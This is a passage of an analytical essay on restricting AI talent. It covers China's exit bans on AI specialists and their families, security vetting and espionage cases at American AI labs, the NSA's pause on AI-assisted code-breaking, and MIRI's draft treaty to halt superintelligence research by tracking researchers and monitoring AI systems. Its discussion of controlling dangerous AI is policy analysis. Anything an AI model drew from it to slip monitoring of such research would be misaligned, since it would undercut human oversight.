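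CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that specialises in export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It treats the article as a clear legal basis for bans such as the one on Manus's chief executive, even when the person has not broken a specific export law. Song and Guan's reading fits the technology clause better. But the difference may matter little in practice, because an older law, in force since 2013, already let government departments stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security and interests. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor quoted by Asia Times, said the new regulation names one situation of that kind. Six months before the regulation took effect, the Manus founders learned that they could not leave China.

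Article 4 also allows bans of six months to three years on people who have committed certain travel offences or harmed national security by breaking the law abroad. The technology clause sets no time limit, unlike Russia's restrictions on people who have handled state secrets.

Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The article does not describe the redress. It also lets the department withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily invoke this exception in a technology case, so some people might first learn of a ban at the airport. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only once there were cases.

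Rules on foreign investment that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, training people across borders or giving foreign partners technical guidance, if this would involve exports that China prohibits. Song and Guan advise technology companies to check what employees will share before they travel, keep written records, and consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. The rules are an attempt to regulate tacit knowledge, and they leave much of the supervision to employers, who know better than customs officers what their engineers can do.

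### Spouses and children

On 28 September, less than two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that some executives of AI and chip companies had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval to go abroad, even for a short trip. According to another Newtalk article, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the requirement was not a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. The government planned to add more people over time.

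The technology clause cannot explain this extension, because neither a child who has never exported anything nor a researcher whom officials list for being talented has violated export controls. Song and Guan draw a distinction that may help explain how the system works. An organisation that holds its employees' passports or requires approval for trips is applying internal rules, whereas border officers can stop someone only after a competent authority has formally banned that person from leaving and notified them. Song and Guan were writing about public officials, so the same may not be true of AI specialists at private firms. If it is, a specialist who travelled without permission might get through the airport but risk punishment at work. It is unclear how someone could appeal against a refusal.

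吳 reports speculation that officials would say the family rule protects relatives, but that its real purpose was to stop whole households from fleeing. The rule would help prevent this, because an engineer who attends a conference in California while their family stays in Hangzhou has a strong reason to return.

### Reasons for the controls

The government has defended the regulation in public. In Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer article, leaders of the justice and public security ministries and the immigration agency said that some citizens had left in breach of the rules and illegally transferred technology abroad. They also mentioned people who went abroad to run gambling and telephone fraud. An article on a state news site, 郭 (2026), *“出境将全面收紧 普通人出境变难”系误读新规*, said that it was a misreading of the regulation to think ordinary people would find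 it harder to travel.

On AI, Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted to keep important technology and expertise from reaching the United States, and that the sale of Manus had increased their concern, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times made a similar argument about batteries, solar cells and rare earths. He said foreign companies had got around China's export controls by hiring Chinese engineers to build identical factories elsewhere, offering them higher pay, residence permits and shares.

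The travel controls make most sense as a way to keep the teams that build AI models. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation in AI, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have both released models that anyone can download. A rival can study those models without hiring the people who made them, but it would learn less about the failed experiments and practical judgement behind the models, and it would not gain a team that could build the next one.

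### Effects on researchers and companies

China got the outcome it wanted with Manus, although the order to cancel the sale might have been enough without a travel ban. The case may persuade some founders to keep their companies in China and others to leave sooner, before they have built anything that officials would want to keep.

Bloomberg predicted that researchers with international ambitions would have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also suggested that the restrictions could backfire. They could also hurt recruitment from abroad. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. China has attracted researchers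 with generous funding and large teams. Song-Chun Zhu, for example, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a well-funded AI institute in Beijing. If officials list people by importance, the scientists China most wants to attract have the most reason to worry about being unable to leave.

These forecasts can't yet be tested well because the restrictions are too recent. Career choices change slowly, and the effect of the restrictions on them may be as hard to isolate as the effect of the China Initiative. Attendance at foreign conferences should change sooner, since a listed researcher needs approval for each trip. But a fall in attendance could also result from visa refusals or tighter budgets.

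## Vetting and proposed clearances at American AI companies

American AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which of their staff to trust, because commercial AI work does not normally require a clearance. In autumn 2026 the government began to intervene. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked leading companies to pause AI research into breaking encryption. By December the NSA was considering whether people who do this research should need clearances.

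### How companies guard against spies

An AI company has to protect its model weights and its methods. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A company can keep the weights in a few places and record who opens them. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began requiring two people to approve access to its weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. However, the security standard it adopted did not cover employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, so Anthropic still had to choose those employees carefully.

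Methods are harder to protect because researchers carry many of them in their heads. OpenAI has used a form of compartmentation. While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that colleagues were in the project's "tent" before discussing the model with them in shared parts of the office.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation into security at AI companies. OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk, and it has recruited from the intelligence agencies for this work. It said in a filing to investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and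 that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

The companies have also recruited prominent former officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes a former deputy director of the CIA. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures for less senior hires, most of them on salaries of $200,000 to $500,000. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's hires rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. The figures show that companies are more worried about spies, but they don't measure whether the companies have become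 better at catching them.

### Thefts that reached court

The most important prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. From May 2022 he copied confidential material about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He pasted the material into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing for more than a year. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison.

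Earlier cases involved self-driving cars and ended in lighter punishments. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google before joining Uber and pleaded guilty to stealing one of them. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. The FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, at San Jose airport in 2018 as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to about four months in prison.

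In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room. According to Ma, the Justice Department alleges that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If so, a company that screened only for links to China could have missed him.

Prosecutors won these convictions because the defendants had copied files, which left evidence. A researcher who memorises what worked and takes a job with a competitor leaves much less evidence. Trade-secret law does not prevent people from using their general skill in a new job, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a rival.

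### What the law already requires

Export law restricts what companies can tell some of their employees. If an American company needs a licence to send a technology to China, it also needs one to explain that technology to a Chinese citizen working in California on a temporary visa. This is known as a deemed export, because the law treats the conversation as an export to the employee's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum.

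The rule applies only to technology on the government's control list, which has mostly excluded general skill at training AI models. In 2018 the Trump administration considered adding AI, according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018). The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models in January 2025, but four months later the Commerce Department said it would not enforce that addition. Academic research is generally exempt from deemed-export rules, but only if the researchers intend to publish, so the exemption would be of little use to companies that now keep their best methods secret.

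An employer that excludes more foreigners than export law requires may break discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company cannot reject an American citizen for having been born in China. Immigration law also bars most employers from preferring citizens to refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but this protection does not cover people on temporary visas. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had said that export law prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

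Both laws make exceptions for jobs in which a law or executive order imposes a security requirement. A formal clearance rule could therefore let AI companies exclude people they could not legally exclude on their own. An informal request from an intelligence agency might not give companies the same protection.

### Stricter or looser vetting of foreign researchers

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American AI companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Risk-based vetting generally means matching the depth of a check to what the job gives access to, and judging candidates on evidence about them as individuals. A company might closely vet anyone who could copy its model weights, regardless of nationality, and run a much lighter check on someone who designs its website.

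Others want much stricter rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies close to superintelligence would need clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. One good argument for involving the government is that companies cannot search secret intelligence files, so they may hire someone the FBI already suspects. Foreign governments can also threaten an employee's relatives abroad, even if the employee answered the job application honestly.

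The case for looser rules is that vetting by nationality would drive away many useful people to stop a few spies, and would miss spies of other nationalities. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, three were born in the United States. Qian Xuesen decided to leave for China soon after losing his clearance, and many scientists of Chinese descent considered leaving during the China Initiative. But most foreign espionage cases involving AI have concerned China, so it would be unwise to ignore connections to its government or companies. Khawam and Schnabel's approach seems the most sensible of these, provided that companies do not quietly treat a Chinese surname as a risk in itself.

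### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption protects bank transfers, websites and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

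The NSA asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to stop their AI-powered cryptography work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three did. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's effectively stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff not to use the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

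Despite the pause, Anthropic published four papers on 30 November on a theoretical attack against new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. The companies have not published their more sensitive findings, which concern encryption already in use.

On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to the new post-quantum cryptography standards. The NSA and two other government offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws did not affect the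 post-quantum standards.

Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected systems or said how serious the weaknesses are (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). People familiar with the findings told the *Financial Times* that RSA-2048, a standard that protects many websites and much online banking, was not compromised.

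### The rules the NSA is weighing

On 6 December Reuters reported that the agency had shared three proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

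The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, so its reasons come from other people's accounts. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable because a mathematical attack may fit in a short document that any competent cryptographer could use, whereas a weapons designer's judgement takes years to pass on. Replacing vulnerable encryption also takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Keeping an attack secret until organisations have converted their systems would prevent harm, as long as nobody else discovers it.

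OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work, and called encryption a special case. Both companies were less accommodating in the joint statement. They said they were strengthening safeguards on their models, but defended their research as a way to give defenders time and pointed out that other countries have laboratories too.

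Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A clearance rule could cause a longer delay, since a new top-secret clearance takes about eight months on average, more than twice the estimated Chinese lag.

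Foreign staff would be worse off because clearances normally require American citizenship. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. The government could even classify some foreign cryptographers' results and bar the cryptographers from reading their own work.

Soghoian also doubted that the NSA was the right agency to see discoveries first, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," he said, as quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). An agency that learned of a flaw first would have a reason to exploit it before warning the public. The December warning is some evidence against this suspicion, since the NSA urged users to abandon the weaker systems.

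*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of the NSA's case. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing research, because people trust an encryption system only after experts have tried hard to break it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) similarly warns that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed to attack. These arguments are strong against a long pause but weaker against a first look, which would delay publication while letting the research continue.

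Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how many people they would cover. Their legal basis is also unclear. Cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. The current classification order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The NSA could meet that condition by hiring the companies to do the research. The Commerce Department could try export controls instead, or Congress could pass a new law. For now the NSA depends on the companies' cooperation, though they would find it hard to refuse a government that can buy or block their products.

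### Earlier attempts to restrict cryptography

American officials had earlier tried to control research on cryptography. In the mid-1970s computer scientists at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Until then the security agencies had done most research on codes and expected to keep control of it. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, the NSA first tried to prevent publication, then sought control over government standards, and in the 1990s turned to export controls.

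In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of a conference, warning that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms-export law. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers were confident they could defend Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, but less sure about his students, so Hellman presented their papers. The next year the government used a patent law to impose secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices, then withdrew both orders after protests.

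In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the agency could only ask for changes. In 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli cryptographers who had already presented their work abroad. The office soon withdrew the order.

The disputes of the 1990s were mainly about the public's use of strong encryption. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let government agencies obtain the keys. Critics objected to the government holding spare keys, according to the privacy group EPIC, and officials spent several years proposing that an approved third party hold them instead. Export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for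 three years after his free encryption program spread overseas, but never charged him.

The government lifted most of these export controls in 2000. By then online shops and banks needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and anyone could download it. Some courts had also ruled that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The restrictions were still harming security in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weakened ciphers of the 1990s.

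The NSA has more leverage in 2026 than it had over academics in the 1970s, who needed little more than paper and a modest computer. The most advanced code-breaking research now uses models that a few companies control. The NSA's aim is also easier to defend. In the 1990s officials wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading, but the NSA now wants people to adopt it before anyone can use the new attacks. That argument supports secrecy while the world replaces its old encryption. It gives less support to permanent clearances, and none of the reported proposals has an end date.

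## A draft treaty that would monitor AI researchers

The NSA's proposals would let code-breaking research continue under supervision. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement that would stop a much larger body of research and have governments keep track of the people able to do it. They fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development, possibly for decades, until someone can show how to build it safely. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

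The coalition, led by the United States and China, would cap training at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. DeepSeek used about three times that much for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

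### Why the draft limits research as well as computation

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because a cluster of that size would take too long to reach the training limit. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they need is:

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

If better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of *r* each year, the two years of training would shrink to 2 / *r*ᵗ years after *t* years. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 after five years, and the 16 chips would need about three days.

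The limit on unreported training would weaken too. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the original protection, officials would have to cut the permitted cluster size by two-thirds every year. The limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually officials would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

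The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, though this is mainly meant to measure the cost of running models, not training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a median of about 10 from direct comparisons of models, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found rates of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023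 and 2025 and predicts about 20 for the following year.

| Yearly improvement | Reduction in computation after five years | Time needed on 16 H100s after five years | Years until an unreported run matches today's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32× | 23 days | 6.6 |
| 2.5× | 98× | 7 days | 5.0 |
| 3× | 243× | 3 days | 4.2 |
| 6× | 7,776× | 2 hours | 2.6 |
| 10× | 100,000× | 11 minutes | 2.0 |
| 20× | 3.2 million× | 20 seconds | 1.5 |

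The bottom rows are not realistic forecasts. As Epoch AI points out, a tenfold yearly rate would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and whose algorithms do not look that different. Much of the gain probably came from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also attributes most of the measured improvement to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, so someone with 16 chips could not count on getting all of it.

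A compute limit alone would also slow research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), written by a co-author of the draft treaty, cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half the innovations in two leading models. Researchers could legally do that work on an unmonitored cluster. A compute limit alone would therefore probably stay effective for longer than the threefold figure suggests, but it would still weaken over time.

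Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for restricting research. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, which could undermine the agreement with little warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The second is that someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computation than current methods, and a compute limit would not stop it.

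One plan for a halt, summarised in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), treats restrictions on research as a helpful addition that may not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. Such a delay without research restrictions is more plausible if progress depends heavily on large experiments. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they hope to keep their research ban narrow.

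### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII would restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training a model on chips scattered outside monitored sites, and better designs or manufacturing methods for AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling.

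A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide which restricted research to ban and which to control. Controlled research could continue under government monitoring, and the technical body could review it. Each country would have to prevent anyone on its territory from doing banned research, and promise not to assist or share such research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The draft lists so many activities because a company in one country might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

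The line between general and specific research would be hard to draw. A cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays might work just as well for a general-purpose model. The restrictions could also change quickly enough to make a doctoral student's thesis topic illegal halfway through the degree. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen them immediately for thirty days, after which the wider restrictions would need approval from an Executive Council on which the United States and China each had a veto.

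Inspectors would have one fairly objective way to detect violations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

### Interviews, auditors and penalties

Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what research was banned and punish violations. It would also need to give them a secure way to report any banned discovery they made by accident. Scher and colleagues do not set specific penalties, but they think severe ones may be necessary. In a footnote, they suggest that countries could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

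The article also lists measures that the coalition could use to check on researchers:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview.
- Officials could monitor where these people work.
- Auditors from the two countries could work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

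Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Another version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under *Article IX* of that version, officials could monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The paper leaves out whereabouts. The book's version also assigns the interviews to an international agency, which *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* places under a council of 15 countries.

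The paper's version would therefore track researchers less closely but expose them more to a rival state. American and Chinese officials would question each other's researchers, the kind of contact that Soviet and American rules for nuclear scientists were meant to limit. An interviewer looking for violations could also learn which researchers were worth recruiting.

### Informants and inspections

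Spy satellites could not detect a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers, so the coalition would need informants. Article X would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. Governments would have to stop employers from dismissing or blacklisting them, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them. Member countries would offer asylum and safe passage to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but recognise that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

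Articles VIII to X do not limit researchers' foreign travel, and asylum for informants would work only if they could leave their country. China's travel permission system, which also covers some specialists' families, would be an obstacle.

The coalition could also order a challenge inspection of a suspected site if the Executive Council agreed unanimously, and the host country would then have to give access within 24 hours. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The paper compensates for this by having the two countries run their own checks through their intelligence agencies. In the book's version, a majority of the 15 council members could approve an inspection.

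### How well the precedents fit

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for most of these measures. They caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure but doesn't show that it will work. Many of the precedents also had a different purpose from the treaty's measures.

The closest nuclear precedent for Article VIII is the born-secret rule of 1946, which also binds private citizens. But that rule governs who may share nuclear information, and the weapons laboratories kept producing more of it. The prison terms that Scher and colleagues cite from the same 1946 law also punished unauthorised disclosure, not research.

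They also cite the Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War, and Project Overcast, which brought German rocket engineers to the United States. These are poor models for a ban, because the American government hired the rocket engineers to keep building rockets.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a better match because it lets officials forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. But they act on one patent application at a time, after the invention exists. Scher and colleagues also point to the old export rules on cryptography, which failed to stop strong encryption from spreading.

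They cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent for monitoring employment, although it could not check what scientists did on days it did not pay for. The centre is a better precedent for their suggestion to offer incentives to researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement.

International inspectors already question staff at nuclear and chemical sites, but mainly about the site itself. Article IX would have officials question people because of what they know, wherever they now work. The embedded auditors resemble the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. Those inspectors can examine pumps and valves, but an auditor at an AI company would have to judge whether a code change was a new training method. The model for challenge inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no country has ever requested one, according to Scher.

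Asylum has a closer precedent in a 1949 law that let the CIA bring up to a hundred defectors a year to the United States with their immediate families. That law was designed to help American intelligence, though, whereas an informant under the treaty might need protection from the American government.

The best precedent for a research ban comes from biology. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up voluntary guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They limited the research itself, and scientists accepted them before anyone had been harmed. But those scientists wrote the rules themselves and could continue most of their work, whereas a ban on AI research would require many researchers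 to give up the work their employers now pay them to do.

### The reply to the charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse several parts of the plan, including the tracking of researchers. Their main reply is that the world is heading for something worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence and could control it, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power, with few ways to remove them. Preventing superintelligence, in their view, would give governments time to set up proper oversight.

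They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal limits and transparency for any new powers the agreement would give governments.

The main reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible would see new surveillance powers with little benefit. Existing surveillance does little to justify more, because officials have misused such powers before, including against Oppenheimer. International control would offer limited protection against such misuse. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and the Chinese government already limits where its AI specialists can travel.

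### Other proposals

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban. They include software that monitors researchers' work devices, AI programs that check a company's code for banned methods, international search warrants and sting operations. Organisations might also have to submit regular statements that nobody there was doing banned research, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Informants could receive rewards like those the American financial regulator offers, which are 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher notes that some of the 28 measures might prove undesirable.

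The list also includes polygraphs. Scher acknowledges the doubts about their reliability but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Most of the people investigated would probably be innocent, as in the National Research Council's example.

Scher estimates that criminal penalties, which could include prison, would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting the work to a tenth would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to about 1.12-fold, and after five years the 16 chips would need 14 months instead of three days. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and a smaller group would do so less.

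*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists capabilities that governments would need for a halt. These include tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, much as the draft treaty would. It also suggests that developers instruct their AI models not to help speed up AI research. The paper also describes a very different plan, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it.

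*The Closing Window* (2026) combines a compute limit with research restrictions, as the MIRI draft does, but aims to preserve the option of a halt. Governments would make sure they could impose the restrictions, and would impose them if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous. People could keep using existing models. If someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, officials would also have to monitor how people used it, including whether they used it for AI research.

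AI systems that do research are also a problem for the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI much by themselves. Tadepalli notes that by October 2026 AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring an AI system would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person, but the system would be much harder to find, and its owner could easily copy it.

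## Whether machine-learning researchers could be controlled in the same way

Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of AI researchers because few people have the skills to build advanced systems. Nuclear weapons programmes were easier to control for other reasons too. Each employed mostly citizens of one country, who knew a great deal that nobody had published. They also needed reactors, enrichment plants and test sites, which a government could fence off. AI research is harder to control in all these respects, though the number of researchers is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

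### How many people there are

The notes to the draft treaty estimate that hundreds of people are critical to building the most advanced models. The only evidence they cite is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That is one executive's opinion about whom to trust, and more people may be able to do the work.

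The next estimate, 5,000 researchers at leading companies, has a better basis. Scher and colleagues added up the published contributor lists for six models, which ranged from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got a total of 2,708. They nearly doubled it to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not give enough detail about their staff. But a list for one model omits people who worked only on the company's other models. The DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors, whereas Hoover Institution (2026) found 356 across DeepSeek's seven main papers. If the other lists omit the same proportion of researchers, the true figure is nearly 9,000. Some of the 356 have probably left DeepSeek, but a government would still want to track them because of what they know.

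Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, without giving a source. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 101,120 attendances at 16 conferences in 2025, including people who watched online. Someone who went to three conferences counts three times, so the two figures agree if the average attendee went to about 1.4 conferences. But attendance is only a rough guide to skill, because it includes beginners and leaves out company researchers who don't attend.

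A count of people who have produced AI research is much larger. Stanford HAI's figures for 21 countries, not including China, add up to about 523,000 leading authors and inventors, of whom 220,520 are in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives figures showing that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a researcher, but the world total must be well above half a million.

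Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They cite the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular online course.

| AI group | Estimated size | Nuclear group for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Key people | Hundreds | A few dozen fully experienced American weapons designers |
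| Researchers at leading companies | 5,000 to 9,000 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos in 1945 |
| Conference attendees | About 70,000 | Nearly 121,000 people with Energy Department clearances under continuous checks in 2026 |
| Leading authors and inventors outside China | About 523,000 | About 750,000 residents of the Soviet closed nuclear cities |
| People with basic skills | Millions or tens of millions | None |

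Governments have therefore already controlled groups as large as most of these. Only the people with basic skills are clearly too numerous.

### Where researchers come from and who employs them

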